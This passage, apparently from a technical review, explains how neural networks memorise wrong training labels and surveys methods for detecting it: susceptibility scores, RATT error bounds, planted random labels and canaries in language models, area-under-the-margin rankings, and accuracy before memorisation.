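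- Complexity was a poor detector of wrong labels. It ranked a random wrongly labelled image above a random rightly labelled one 71% of the time with 20% noise and 40% of the time with 80% noise, where guessing gives 50%. The best established score, which uses the recorded label, managed at least 97%.
- Rescaling the network's outputs, which doesn't change its answers, moved the peak by many epochs in some runs.
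- The path of the averages during training varied more between repeated runs than between some noise rates.

The main runs did not test the hypothesis that complexity would stop distinguishing noisy from clean training once the network had fitted every label, because none of the runs with wrong labels reached 99.9% training accuracy. In later runs that did reach it, using another training algorithm, complexity still distinguished the two.

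A prediction about early stopping was confirmed, but only in comparison with weak alternatives. Stopping at the complexity peak lost at most 0.4 points of clean test accuracy at noise rates of 20% and 40%, but 31 points at 60% and 60 points at 80%. Using 1,000 noisy validation examples to choose the stopping epoch lost at most 2.0 points on average at any of these rates. A version of Yuan and colleagues' rule based on changing predictions lost at most 1.1 points.

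### Addition with 5% false sums

The digit networks lost accuracy as they memorised, but this doesn't always happen. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to add two four-digit numbers. Of the 40,000 training sums, 5% had false answers. Every digit of a false answer differed from the corresponding digit of the true one, so ordinary addition would get none of its digits. For example, a false sum might be $3012+2473=7143$, when the correct answer is 5485.

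The main model had four layers and was trained from scratch. Du and colleagues tracked its accuracy on the first digit of the answer for 12,000 training steps, about 600 passes through the data. By step 4,000, it gave the correct first digit for nearly all the corrupted sums, although it had never seen their correct answers. After step 5,000, $R$ began to fall and $M$ began to rise. By the end, the model reproduced nearly all the false answers but was still almost perfect on 10,000 new sums with correct labels.

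The order was the same as on MNIST, but memorisation had almost no effect on new examples. The lower noise rate can explain only part of the difference. When 20% of the labels were wrong, memorising them lowered the digit network's test accuracy by about 12 points, so 5% might have lowered it by about three if the loss were proportional. Addition also follows an exact rule, which may make it easier for a model to store exceptions without changing its other answers. Probes of the model's internal activity suggest that it still computed the correct sums after memorising the false ones. Du and colleagues got similar results with 2% and 10% false sums, but expect generalisation to collapse at much higher rates. Because the same $M$ can accompany very different losses in test accuracy, the procedure also records clean test accuracy.

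Before memorisation began, $R$ closely matched accuracy on new sums. This makes sense because a wrongly labelled example works much like a held-out one until the model starts to fit the wrong label. On MNIST, $R$ at epoch 5 was also within four points of the best test accuracy at all four intermediate noise rates.

In a second task, models answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" by combining two facts. They also learned to give the true answers to many corrupted questions before memorising the false ones, but $R$ never reached 100%.

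Both tasks used models trained from scratch, but developers often fine-tune a language model that can already do part of the task. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on worked solutions that ended in wrong answers. When the model was tested on the same questions, its accuracy against the true answers rose from 13.1% to 34.6%, nearly as high as the 36.4% it reached with correct solutions. The model had learned something useful from the flawed solutions. But an $R$ of 34.6% is compatible with any $M$ up to 65.4%, so we can't tell from $R$ alone how many wrong answers the model memorised.

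### When the errors follow a pattern

If the errors are random, a model can match wrong labels more often than chance only by memorising them. If the errors are systematic, as with the mislabelled foxes in snow, the model can also match them by learning the pattern, so $M$ could be near 100% even if the model had memorised no individual picture.

One can tell the two apart by measuring $M$ on wrongly labelled examples that the model did not train on. Rączkowska, Osowska-Kurczab and colleagues (2024) did this in *AlleNoise* with 502,310 product titles from Allegro, a Polish online marketplace. There were 5,692 categories, and sellers had listed 15% of the products in the wrong one. The correct categories came from customer complaints and the company's experts. The researchers also made versions of the dataset with artificial errors at the same rate.

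On held-out products, $M$ was close to zero for symmetric and pair-flip noise. It was 2% to 8% when the artificial errors swapped closely related categories or categories that a classifier tended to confuse. For the sellers' real errors, it reached as much as 70%. The models had learned recurring errors, such as listing all-season tyres under "summer tyres", and repeated them on new products.

In the earlier formula for the difference between noisy and clean accuracy, $u$ is $M$ and $v$ is $R$, both measured on held-out examples. If a model repeats 70% of the sellers' errors, it can correct at most 30% of them. With 15% wrong labels, a test set labelled by sellers would therefore overstate the model's accuracy by between $0.15\times(70-30)=6$ and $0.15\times70=10.5$ percentage points.

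The artificial errors also understated the loss of accuracy. Ordinary training reached 74.9% clean test accuracy with correct labels, 70.8% to 72.0% with the artificial errors and 63.7% with the real ones. A developer who tried the procedure only with artificial errors would have expected to lose three or four points instead of eleven. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) also found that human errors made learning harder than artificial errors at the same rate.

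More realistic artificial errors may narrow this gap. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) creates errors by degrading the inputs, for example by adding specks that fill the gaps in a handwritten digit until a different digit becomes the most plausible label. The experimenter knows which labels are wrong and what caused each error. But people may mislabel examples for other reasons, such as a seller's preference for a popular category.

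If nobody has identified the errors in a dataset, the procedure can't measure $M$ or $R$ on them. An experimenter can plant random labels in the data and check whether the model fits those, but this won't show whether the model has learned a pattern in the real errors.

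## Planting random labels when the real errors are unknown

When nobody knows which labels are wrong, an experimenter can try planted random labels on a temporary copy of the model, or mix them into the training data and see whether the model fits them.

### Susceptibility to noisy labels

Accurate networks tend to be slow to learn wrong labels. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization*, Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran (2022) trained the same type of image network on CIFAR-10 twice, once with correct labels and once with half of the labels randomised. The clean test accuracies were 95.4% and 58.4%. They then trained each network on a single picture of a deer labelled "cat". The less accurate network learned the wrong label after two updates, and the more accurate one after 99. When the new picture had a correct label, more accurate networks typically learned the label faster than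 less accurate ones.

Their measure, susceptibility to noisy labels, turns this resistance into a score:

1. Take a batch of 128 inputs, either unlabelled or from the training set with the labels removed, and give each one a random class.
2. After each epoch of ordinary training, calculate the model's loss on this batch.
3. Copy the model, train the copy on the batch for a single update, and calculate the loss again.
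4. Record how far the loss fell, discard the copy and continue training the original.
5. Average the falls over all the epochs so far.

If $W_\tau$ is the model after epoch $\tau$, $\tilde W_\tau$ the copy after its one update and $\tilde L$ the loss on the random batch, the susceptibility at epoch $t$ is

$$\zeta(t)=\frac{1}{t}\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\left[\tilde L(W_\tau)-\tilde L(\tilde W_\tau)\right].$$

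A high value means the model readily changes its predictions to fit random labels. The average is necessary because many training schedules make updates very small towards the end, so a single step then would reveal little about any model.

The method adds very little computation. On CIFAR-10, it adds one update per epoch to about 390 ordinary ones, and it takes no data away from training. But it has to run during training or on saved checkpoints, because a finished model alone isn't enough to calculate the full average.

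To check the measure, Forouzesh and colleagues needed datasets with known errors. Across networks trained on CIFAR-10 with half of the labels randomised, $\zeta$ had a correlation of 0.88 with $M$. With a tenth of the labels randomised, the correlation was 0.63. (Some random labels are correct by chance, so the noise rates were 45% and 9%.)

### Choosing models by susceptibility and training accuracy

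Low susceptibility isn't enough to identify a good model, because a model that gives the same answer to every input also resists random labels. Forouzesh and colleagues therefore combine susceptibility with training accuracy. Among models that have memorised few wrong labels, higher training accuracy mostly means a better fit to the right labels.

Among their CIFAR-10 models with half of the labels randomised, the correlation between training accuracy and clean test accuracy was 0.608. It rose to 0.951 after they removed the half of the models with the highest susceptibility. The change was larger on MNIST, from −0.77 to 0.86. Before the filtering, MNIST models that fitted their training labels better tended to have lower test accuracy.

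They also divided the models into four groups, using the average susceptibility and training accuracy as cut-offs. The table gives each group's average clean test accuracy in per cent. Animal-10N is a set of animal photographs with labels from search engines, and CIFAR-10N is CIFAR-10 with labels from human annotators.

| Training accuracy | Susceptibility | CIFAR-10, half randomised | Clothing1M | Animal-10N | CIFAR-10N |
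|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 76.0 | 61.8 | 96.4 | 87.2 |
| High | High | 70.6 | 57.9 | 92.5 | 85.4 |
| Low | Low | 52.5 | 51.3 | 91.2 | 77.9 |
| Low | High | 58.2 | 51.4 | 89.4 | 78.5 |

The group of models with high training accuracy and low susceptibility did best on all four datasets. For the three datasets with naturally occurring errors, the researchers reported test accuracy but not $M$, so the results support this way of choosing models but don't confirm that $\zeta$ tracks the memorisation of real errors.

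The groups are also relative to the models being compared, so there is no fixed value of $\zeta$ above which a model is bad. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the models with low training accuracy and high susceptibility averaged 85.2%, only 3.5 points below the selected group.

One could instead rank models by accuracy on a noisy validation set. With 128 examples, the rank correlation with clean test accuracy was 0.46 for noisy validation and 0.89 for the susceptibility method. With 10,000 examples, noisy validation was slightly better, at 0.96 against 0.91. The comparison probably favours the susceptibility method, because that method's figures cover only the half of the models that passed the filter.

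Susceptibility can also reveal memorisation that a validation score misses. In runs with a tenth of the labels randomised, some networks memorised every wrong label and still had high clean test accuracy. Some networks that had memorised less were no more accurate, so a high $\zeta$ doesn't prove that a model is inaccurate. Neither $\zeta$ nor $M$ was correlated with the success of adversarial attacks, so a low $\zeta$ doesn't show that a model is robust.

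### RATT: bounding the error with random labels

In an older test, the experimenter plants some random labels in the training set, retrains the model and measures how far training accuracy falls. The test assumes that a model that resists memorisation will show a large fall. But when Forouzesh and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with half of the labels already randomised, the networks with larger falls had memorised slightly more of the original errors.

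*RATT* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2021), short for "Randomly Assign, Train and Track", uses planted labels to calculate an upper limit on a model's error. The model is trained on $n$ correctly labelled examples together with $m$ unlabelled ones that have been given random labels. If the model fits the correct labels but not the random ones, its error on new examples must be low.

The argument starts with the planted labels that are wrong. Suppose a model has memorised none of them. With $k$ classes, it then matches a wrong planted label only by chance, with a probability equal to its error rate divided by $k-1$. Memorisation can only make matches more common, so

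$$\text{error on new examples}\le (k-1)M,$$

apart from sampling error. Nobody knows which planted labels are wrong, but $M$ can still be worked out. About $1/k$ of the planted labels are right by chance, and the model's error on those should be close to its error on the correctly labelled set. Write $E_S$ for the training error on the correctly labelled set and $E_R$ for the training error on the randomly labelled set. Then $E_R$ is approximately $E_S/k+(k-1)(1-M)/k$. Solving for $M$ turns the limit into $E_S+(k-1)-kE_R$.

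For two classes, the full bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\text{error}\le E_S+1-2E_R+\left(\sqrt2\,E_R+2+\frac{m}{2n}\right)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{m}}.$$

The last term allows for sampling error. If a model gets 2% of the correct labels wrong and 48% of the random labels wrong, the other terms limit its error to $0.02+1-0.96=6\%$. If it fits every label, the limit is 100%. RATT therefore can't certify such a model, even one that does well on new examples, so it needs early stopping or another way to limit memorisation.

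The theorem assumes that the labelled and unlabelled examples come from the same source, that the planted labels are uniformly random, that $m$ is smaller than $n$, and that training finds the model with the fewest errors on the combined data. Garg and colleagues prove a similar result for linear models trained in the usual way, under a mild stability condition. For deep networks, they must assume that the network matches wrong planted labels in its training data at least about as often as it would match wrong labels on new examples. This assumption seems reasonable, and none of their experiments violated the bound.

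One experiment tested RATT on BERT, a language model, fine-tuned to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The training set had 20,000 correctly labelled reviews and 4,000 with random labels. RATT guaranteed an accuracy of at least 79.8%, and the actual accuracy was 88.0%. At these sample sizes and $\delta=0.1$, the sampling term is about 8.5 points, enough to explain the whole 8.2-point gap.

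The bound becomes much weaker with more classes because, with $k$ classes, each point of accuracy on the random labels above chance raises the limit on the error by $k$ points. For a network trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, the main terms gave an accuracy of 76.4%, compared with an actual 88.9%. The sampling term took off 30.7 points, leaving a guarantee of 45.7%. The bound gave no guarantee on CIFAR-100.

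The random labels can also make the model worse. The best accuracy without them was 92.5% for the film reviews and 92.3% for CIFAR-10, although the researchers used the test set to choose when to stop training. If the 8,000 randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images had instead been a correctly labelled test set, the allowance for sampling error would have been about 1.2 points. RATT is therefore mainly useful when unlabelled data are plentiful and developers can't spare labelled examples for testing. Garg and colleagues don't recommend it as a general replacement for held-out data.

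### A separate output for the random labels

*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* avoids this damage by giving the network an extra output layer. Each training image has its ordinary class label and a random one, and the extra layer learns to predict the random label from the network's internal features. Training this layer doesn't change the rest of the network, so the main task is unaffected.

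When the network was trained on ImageNet with the original class labels, the extra layer eventually predicted about 70% of the random labels. It failed to fit them when attached to an untrained network. In the trained network, its accuracy was close to zero when it was attached after the first layer, and increased when it was attached deeper. Training had apparently produced features that distinguished individual images well enough for one simple layer to memorise their labels.

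The researchers had added no wrong class labels, so the 70% doesn't measure how many the network had fitted. A lower figure isn't always better, either. Penalising the network for features that reveal the random labels raised test accuracy on ImageNet by 1.5 points, to 68.5%, but even a weak penalty lowered it on CIFAR-100.

### Planted text in language models

Researchers who train language models often plant text instead of labels. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) shuffled the words and word fragments in about half the blocks of a web text collection, so that GPT-2, a small language model, could complete those blocks only from memory. The developers of *Apertus* (2025), an openly released language model, included random sequences and made-up personal details in its training data so that researchers could study memorisation.

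In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models with up to eight billion parameters. One model in each pair was trained on ordinary text, and the other on the same text plus planted passages, biographies and test questions. They randomly chose how often each planted item appeared, from never to 256 times. This separates the effect of repetition from that of the text itself, since a model may complete a simple sentence correctly without having been trained on it. The planted text made up at most 0.08% of the training data and did not reduce the models' general abilities. But comparing models trained with and without planted text requires a second full training run.

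When an item appeared a fixed number of times, the models memorised it less well if the training set was larger. They could also forget items that appeared only early in training. A planted item may therefore have influenced the model earlier, even if the final model shows no sign of having memorised it.

Results also depend on what else the experimenter plants. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, fine-tuned a 20-billion-parameter model to classify bank customers' questions. They added records in which the model also had to output a random four-digit code. Afterwards they hid each code and checked where the model ranked it among all 10,000 possibilities. When every planted code appeared four times, the median code ranked around 970th. When other codes appeared more often in the same training data, codes that appeared four times typically ranked first.

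How the learning rate changed during training also affected whether early or late records left a stronger trace. *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts* (2026) reports that different tests can give different verdicts on whether a model has memorised a planted item. Results from one planted set and one test are therefore weak evidence about how a model treats its other training data.

### What planted labels miss when errors are systematic

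Schwarzschild and colleagues also varied whether the training input contained the code. The median code ranked first after 16 appearances when the input omitted it, but no better than about 4,350th, close to chance, after 64 appearances when the input included it. In the second case, the model had learned to copy the code from the input instead of memorising it.

A model can also work out the wrong label from the input when label errors are systematic. Suppose two models train on the 4,000 animal photographs in which annotators labelled all 90 snowy foxes "dog". The first model learns this mistake, and the second labels every fox correctly. If both are otherwise perfect and have memorised nothing, there is no reason to expect the first to fit random labels more readily. The first has a training accuracy of 100%, and the second has 97.75%. Choosing by low susceptibility and high training accuracy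 would therefore favour the model that learned the mistake.

RATT would also favour the model that learned the mistake. Its proof requires the labelled examples to come from the same source as the new ones, but not that their labels are true. If the labels contain errors, RATT puts an upper limit on how often the model disagrees with the recorded labels. Suppose both fox models match a quarter of the random labels, as expected by chance with four classes. Before the allowance for sampling error, RATT's upper limit on error is 0% for the model that learned the mistake and 2.25% for the correct model, although their true error rates are 2.25% and 0% respectively.

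If we planted a patterned error, such as labelling every fox photographed at night "dog", the model would probably learn it. But we still wouldn't know whether the annotators had made a similar mistake elsewhere.

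## What the course of training reveals

A network that ends up fitting every training label, including the wrong ones, usually fits some sooner than others. On MNIST with random label errors, networks learned to recognise the digits within about five epochs but began to fit many of the wrong labels only after about ten. A record of how a network learned its labels can therefore often help identify the wrong ones, which is impossible from its final predictions on the training set if they match every label.

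### Why isolated errors come late

Each training example changes the weights in the direction that makes its recorded label more likely. In a linear classifier, the push from example $i$ is

$$(\tilde y_i-p_i)\,x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the input and $p_i$ the predicted probability of a class. Here $\tilde y_i$ is 1 if the recorded label is that class and 0 otherwise. The push is strong when the prediction is far from the recorded label and fades as the model fits it.

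Suppose a network is trained to tell foxes from dogs, and a random 10 of the 100 foxes are labelled "dog". Before training, it gives every picture a 50% chance of being a fox. On the features that all foxes share, the right labels push towards "fox" with a total strength of $90\times0.5=45$, and the wrong ones push towards "dog" with a strength of $10\times0.5=5$. The network therefore learns to classify all 100 as foxes, including the ten with wrong labels. Once the probability reaches 90%, the pushes on the shared features balance, because the right labels have a strength of $90\times0.1=9$ and the wrong ones $10\times0.9=9$. The network can then lower its loss further only by using details that distinguish the ten mislabelled pictures from the others.

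Zhang and colleagues had shown that networks can memorise random labels, which left open whether they also learn real data by memorising one example at a time. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues tested this in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) by training a network for a single epoch from each of 100 random starting points. With real data, the network got many examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. With random inputs or labels, the examples differed much less in difficulty. If the network memorised examples one by one, they should all be about equally hard to learn, so the result on real data suggests that it was using patterns that many examples share.

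"A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks" (Arpit et al., 2017) reports experiments in which 20% to 80% of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10 were randomised. Validation accuracy peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training set, and fell as they fitted the noise. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, slowed the fitting of random labels without much loss of accuracy on real data.

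Liu and colleagues proved in 2020 that a linear classifier can learn from the correct labels first and memorise the wrong ones later. Their theorem concerns two tight clusters of points in a high-dimensional space, where a fixed share of the labels are random. Early in training, the correct labels dominate, and the classifier gets better at predicting the true classes of the wrongly labelled points. The correctly labelled points then contribute less to each update and the wrongly labelled ones contribute more, until the classifier memorises every wrong label. The proof assumes slightly fewer dimensions than examples, which leaves enough directions for the classifier to single out each wrongly labelled point. The theorem shows that this order of learning doesn't require depth, though it doesn't cover deep networks.

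### What to record for each example

Researchers have used this difference in timing to define several scores for individual training examples. All of them compare the model's predictions with the recorded label, so they don't require the true label.

| Score | What one records | What a wrong label tends to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Early loss | The loss on the recorded label after the first few epochs | A high loss |
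| Mean confidence | The probability that the model gives the recorded label, averaged over epochs | A low average |
| Variability | The standard deviation of that probability across epochs | A low value if the probability stays low throughout |
| Forgetting events | How often the model stops predicting a recorded label that it predicted before | Many events |
| Area under the margin | How far the recorded label leads its strongest rival, averaged over epochs | A low or negative average |
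| Second-split forgetting | How soon the model loses a label from one half of the data when training continues on the other half | Early loss of the label |

Dataset cartography plots each example's mean confidence against its variability over training. Low values of both suggest a wrong label or a very hard example, while high variability is more typical of an ambiguous one. Forgetting counts need a separate rule for examples the model never fits, since it can't forget a label it hasn't learned. Second-split forgetting works because the other half of the data contains similar examples that keep reinforcing a correct label, but usually none that support an isolated error.

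Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, introduced the margin score. It uses the network's logits, the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities. If $z_k^{(t)}$ is the logit for class $k$ at epoch $t$, the margin of an example with recorded label $\tilde y$ is

$$m^{(t)}=z_{\tilde y}^{(t)}-\max_{k\neq\tilde y}z_k^{(t)},$$

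and the area under the margin is its average over $T$ epochs:

$$\text{AUM}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}m^{(t)}.$$

A positive margin means that the network predicts the recorded label. Suppose a bird labelled "dog" has margins of −2, −1, 0.5 and 1.5 over four epochs, which average −0.25. A correctly labelled dog with margins of 1, 2, 3 and 4 averages 2.5. At the last epoch the network predicts "dog" for both, but the average margin still separates them because the other birds in the training set outweighed the wrong label for the first two epochs.

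A margin from one epoch is a poor substitute for the average over training. When Pleiss and colleagues followed a correctly labelled image and a mislabelled one through training, the two margins crossed several times, but their running averages stayed apart after the first few epochs. Ranking examples by their average margin also gave almost the same order across different networks, with a correlation of 98%.

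### Setting the threshold with planted examples

A ranking doesn't show where to separate mislabelled images from correctly labelled ones. A fixed cut-off at zero would work on CIFAR-10 with 40% noise, where most images with negative averages were mislabelled. It would fail on CIFAR-100 at the same noise rate, because up to 40% of the correctly labelled images also had negative averages.

Pleiss and colleagues set the cut-off with planted examples:

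1. Choose $N/(c+1)$ of the $N$ training examples at random, where $c$ is the number of classes, and move them to an extra class that doesn't exist.
2. Train the network until the point where the schedule would first reduce the learning rate, and record every example's average margin.
3. Find the value that 99% of the planted examples fall below.
4. Flag every other example at or below that value.
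5. Repeat with different planted examples, to check those that served as planted ones in the first run.

With 45,000 images in ten classes, step 1 moves about 4,090 of them into the extra class. Using an extra class guarantees that every planted label is wrong, whereas a random label from the existing classes might correct an error. Since the planted images have nothing in common, the network can fit their labels only by memorising them. The two shortened runs together take about as long as one normal run.

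The method worked well under symmetric noise. On CIFAR-10 with 40% noise, removing the flagged images and retraining lowered test error from 43.3% to 12.5%. Training only on the correctly labelled images gave 9.7%. On WebVision50, a set of images with labels from web searches, the method removed 17.8% of the data and lowered error from 21.4% to 19.8%. Removing ambiguous images can also lower error, so this doesn't prove that all the removed labels were wrong. On ImageNet, the method flagged only 2.7% of the training images, and removing them didn't reduce error. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that at least about 6% of ImageNet's test labels are wrong, so the method probably missed many errors in the training set.

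A planted threshold can be too low when the noise is pair-flip. Suppose annotators label 40% of birds "dog", and the network has so far learned only how often birds carry each label. In a ten-class dataset, after the planting, about 54.5% of the birds are labelled "bird", 36.4% "dog" and 9.1% as the extra class. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so a bird labelled "dog" has a margin of $\ln(0.364/0.545)=-0.41$, and a planted bird has a margin of $\ln(0.091/0.545)=-1.79$. The wrong labels therefore have much higher margins than the typical planted example and escape detection. If the same 40% of errors were spread evenly over nine wrong classes, each wrong label would have a margin of about −2.6, below that of the planted birds.

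This calculation leaves out the spread between individual images, which may be why the method still worked at 20% pair-flip noise. At 30% and 40% noise, it missed many wrong labels. At 40%, removing the flagged CIFAR-10 images lowered test error only from 43.7% to 41.3%.

*On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) uses the same kind of extra class with a different score, and sets the threshold at the planted examples' average score, a choice the paper calls partly heuristic. If real errors had the same distribution of scores as the planted ones, and that distribution were symmetric, this threshold would miss about half of the real errors. The 99% rule would miss 1% but would also flag more correct labels.

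### How well the scores find errors

*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compared 25 methods on image collections and tables of measurements. Each method flagged as many examples as the dataset had errors, and its score was the share of errors it missed. The number of missed errors therefore equals the number of correct labels flagged by mistake. For example, a method that misses 61 of 1,000 errors also flags 61 correct labels.

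The table gives the percentage of wrong labels that some of the methods missed. CIFAR-10N, Clothing1M and Food-101N (a set of food photographs) contain naturally occurring errors. "First fit" ranks examples by the first epoch at which the network predicts the recorded label. "Margin of averages" averages the predicted probabilities over all epochs, then takes the difference between the logarithms of the recorded label's average and its strongest rival's. The row for confident learning uses the version that flags the labels with the strongest rivals, and each example's predictions come from models that did not train on it.

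| Method | CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | CIFAR-10, 20% pair-flip | CIFAR-100, 20% pair-flip | CIFAR-10N, 9% wrong | Clothing1M, 38% wrong | Food-101N, 19% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 80 | 80 | 80 | 91 | 62 | 81 |
| Loss at the last epoch | 9.0 | 13.3 | 49.3 | 33.9 | 32.3 | 43.8 |
| First fit | 19.2 | 22.0 | 25.8 | 47.1 | 44.9 | 42.8 |
| Mean confidence | 7.6 | 8.1 | 41.4 | 25.2 | 31.6 | 33.1 |
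| Area under the margin | 7.1 | 8.3 | 22.2 | 23.9 | 29.1 | 37.7 |
| Margin of averages | 7.2 | 6.1 | 17.7 | 23.4 | 28.4 | 35.1 |
| Confident learning | 15.0 | 23.8 | 37.7 | 41.6 | 38.3 | 60.1 |

The margin of averages was the most reliable overall, though not always the best. Across the image tests, it missed about 6% to 18% of the artificial errors and 13% to 35% of the natural ones. On tabular data with 20% symmetric noise, it missed from 0.2% of the errors (in a mushroom dataset) to 31% (in a fetal heart rate dataset). Results on one dataset therefore don't reliably predict results on another.

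Averaging over epochs helps because a single epoch can be misleading. First fit does badly because the count ends the first time the model predicts the wrong training label, even if it does so by chance.

Under pair-flip noise, margins work better than confidence because they compare the recorded label with the most probable other class. Suppose a network gives the recorded label a probability of 30% for each of two pictures. For the first picture, seven other classes get 10% each, and for the second, a single class gets 65%. Confidence is the same for both, but the margins are $\ln(0.3/0.1)=1.1$ and $\ln(0.3/0.65)=-0.8$, so only the second picture looks mislabelled.

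Pickler and colleagues found that scoring each example with models that hadn't trained on it usually made margin scores worse, even though those models can't have memorised its label. On CIFAR-10 with pair-flip noise, the share of label errors that the area under the margin missed rose from 8.3% to 18.7%. Each model trains on less data, and scores from different models may not be comparable. The approach did improve single-epoch scores on three datasets where the networks had already memorised many errors.

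In the comparison, the researchers gave every method the true noise rate, which developers seldom know. They also tried using a checked sample of up to 10% of the training data to choose which epochs to average. This rarely changed the ranking of the methods and improved the margin of averages only slightly, so people's time may be better spent correcting the flagged labels.

*ChronoSelect* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) summarises each example's history in four running averages of the network's predictions, from early training to the latest epochs. It treats a label as clean if its loss falls from each average to the next and the network gives the same answers for lightly and heavily altered versions of the picture. If the loss falls this way but the answers differ, the example counts as borderline. If the loss doesn't fall this way, the example counts as noisy, and the method trains on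 it without using its label. The loss on a wrong label also falls while a network memorises it, so the rule depends on catching such labels early.

Developers can also use these scores to check labels in a test set. In *Loss Knows Best*, Alwis, Chandra and colleagues (2026) trained a model on videos of gallbladder surgery and saved a copy after every epoch. For each label in a separate set of videos, they then averaged the loss across the saved copies. Because the model had never trained on these videos, a high average loss means that the label disagrees with what the model learned from its training videos, not that the model was slow to memorise it.

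The researchers gave wrong labels to parts of ten test videos and swapped two phases of the operation in ten others. The score ranked a random wrong frame above a random correct one 92.0% of the time for wrong labels and 78.5% of the time for swapped phases. A model that looked at single frames was close to chance on the swaps, because each frame still matched its label and only the order was wrong. Alwis and colleagues caution that rare or unclear scenes can also have a high loss, so they use the score to choose labels for people to review.

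### Accuracy before memorisation in language models

The order of learning can also help predict how well a language model will do on new questions. In *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on mathematics problems with worked solutions. Many of the fine-tuned models came close to perfect accuracy on the training problems, but their accuracy on new ones varied widely.

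In this work, "memorised" means a model can reproduce the training solution almost word for word. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is low when the model gives a text a high probability. Perplexity is 1 if the model is certain of every token (a word or part of a word) in the solution, and 2 if it gives each token a probability of one half. The researchers counted a solution as memorised once its perplexity fell to a chosen threshold or below.

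They then sampled several answers to each training problem at every epoch. A correct final answer reached by different steps from those in the training solution suggests that the model can solve the problem without copying. Accuracy before memorisation is the best accuracy the model reached on a problem while its perplexity on the training solution was still above the threshold, or its current accuracy if that is lower. For example, if its accuracy on a problem is 20%, 60%, 90% and 100% over four epochs, and it has memorised the solution by the third, accuracy before memorisation is 60%.

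Averaged over the training set, this figure closely matched test accuracy across different learning rates, training lengths and dataset sizes. It explained 94% and 95% of the variation in test accuracy for Llama on two collections of problems, and 97% and 88% for Gemma. For one of these combinations of model and problem collection, the researchers compared it with three earlier measures for predicting the gap between training and test accuracy. Its correlation with the actual gap was 0.98, while the correlations for the other three ranged from −0.72 to 0.59.

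The measure still needs some test data, because the researchers chose the perplexity threshold that made the measure match test accuracy most closely. They used one threshold for each combination of model and task, so they could reuse each one across many training runs.

Accuracy before memorisation can also indicate which individual problems a model solves less reliably. When Kang and colleagues made a model begin its solution with "First" or "We know that", its accuracy dropped sharply on training problems where accuracy before memorisation had been low, and mostly held up on the others. Adding more problems like the ones with low accuracy before memorisation made training 1.5 to 2 times as data-efficient as adding random ones.

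None of this detects wrong labels, because a model can memorise a correct solution as easily as a wrong one. If some of the recorded answers were wrong, accuracy before memorisation would also be measured against those wrong answers. A model that solves 80% of problems would match about 72% of the recorded answers if a random 10% of them were wrong. A test set with the same error rate would give the same figure, so the two accuracies would agree even though both were too low.

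Du and colleagues connect this result to their experiment with false sums, where $R$ matched accuracy on new sums until memorisation began. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) extends this line of work by studying how excessive memorisation during fine-tuning affects generalisation.

It may be possible to predict memorisation in advance. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) trained a classifier on the results of one fine-tuning run, using features of each text taken from the model before fine-tuning. The classifier could then predict which texts other models would memorise, including models of different families and sizes, and it also worked on texts from other fields. The models had 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The study tested whether they reproduced texts word for word, so it doesn't show whether memorisation of wrong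 labels is predictable.

### When wrong labels come first

Some networks fit wrong labels before right ones. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, two-layer networks trained on half of the $113^2=12{,}769$ possible sums modulo 113, some of them with random wrong answers. Each update used the whole training set. The networks fit the wrong answers first with four training algorithms, whether or not they were large enough to fit every label. The difference was larger when fewer answers were wrong.

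The paper analyses this by comparing how fast the loss falls per example in each group. Let $g_c$ be the sum of the pushes from the right labels, $g_n$ the sum from the wrong ones, and $n_c$ and $n_n$ the numbers of examples. For a small update, the rates are proportional to

$$s_c=\frac{g_c\cdot(g_c+g_n)}{n_c},\qquad s_n=\frac{g_n\cdot(g_c+g_n)}{n_n}.$$

Suppose there are 95 right labels and 5 wrong ones, each with a push of length 1. If the right labels all push in the same direction and the wrong ones push in unrelated directions, then $s_c=95^2/95=95$ and $s_n=5/5=1$, so the network learns the right labels much faster, as in the usual case. If all 100 push in unrelated directions, both rates are 1 and the network learns both groups equally fast.

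Modular sums are probably closer to the second case at the start of training. Knowing one of the two numbers reveals nothing about the answer, so there is no simple partial rule for the network to learn first. This could explain why the network doesn't learn the right answers first, as it usually does, but not why it learns the wrong ones first. The paper's explanation is that a small group gets a larger push per example. But the researchers also found that the two groups' pushes partly opposed each other, which in these formulas lowers the smaller group's rate more. The wrong answers must therefore have reinforced one another more, per example, than the right ones did. One possible reason is that no correct answer occurs twice for a given first number, so the right answers are spread more evenly than random ones and more of their pushes cancel out.

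The effect lasted only for the early part of training and may not occur with the small batches that most developers use. This limited exception still shows that the usual order depends on the right labels sharing a pattern that the network can learn quickly.

Grokking is a more serious problem for scores based on timing. In grokking, a network first memorises its training set and learns the general rule only much later. In the same experiments, which ran for up to 200,000 epochs, networks soon reached 100% accuracy on the training labels, including the wrong ones, but test accuracy improved substantially only after much more training. Test accuracy rose sooner when fewer labels were wrong and, with two of the training algorithms, when the penalty on large weights was stronger.

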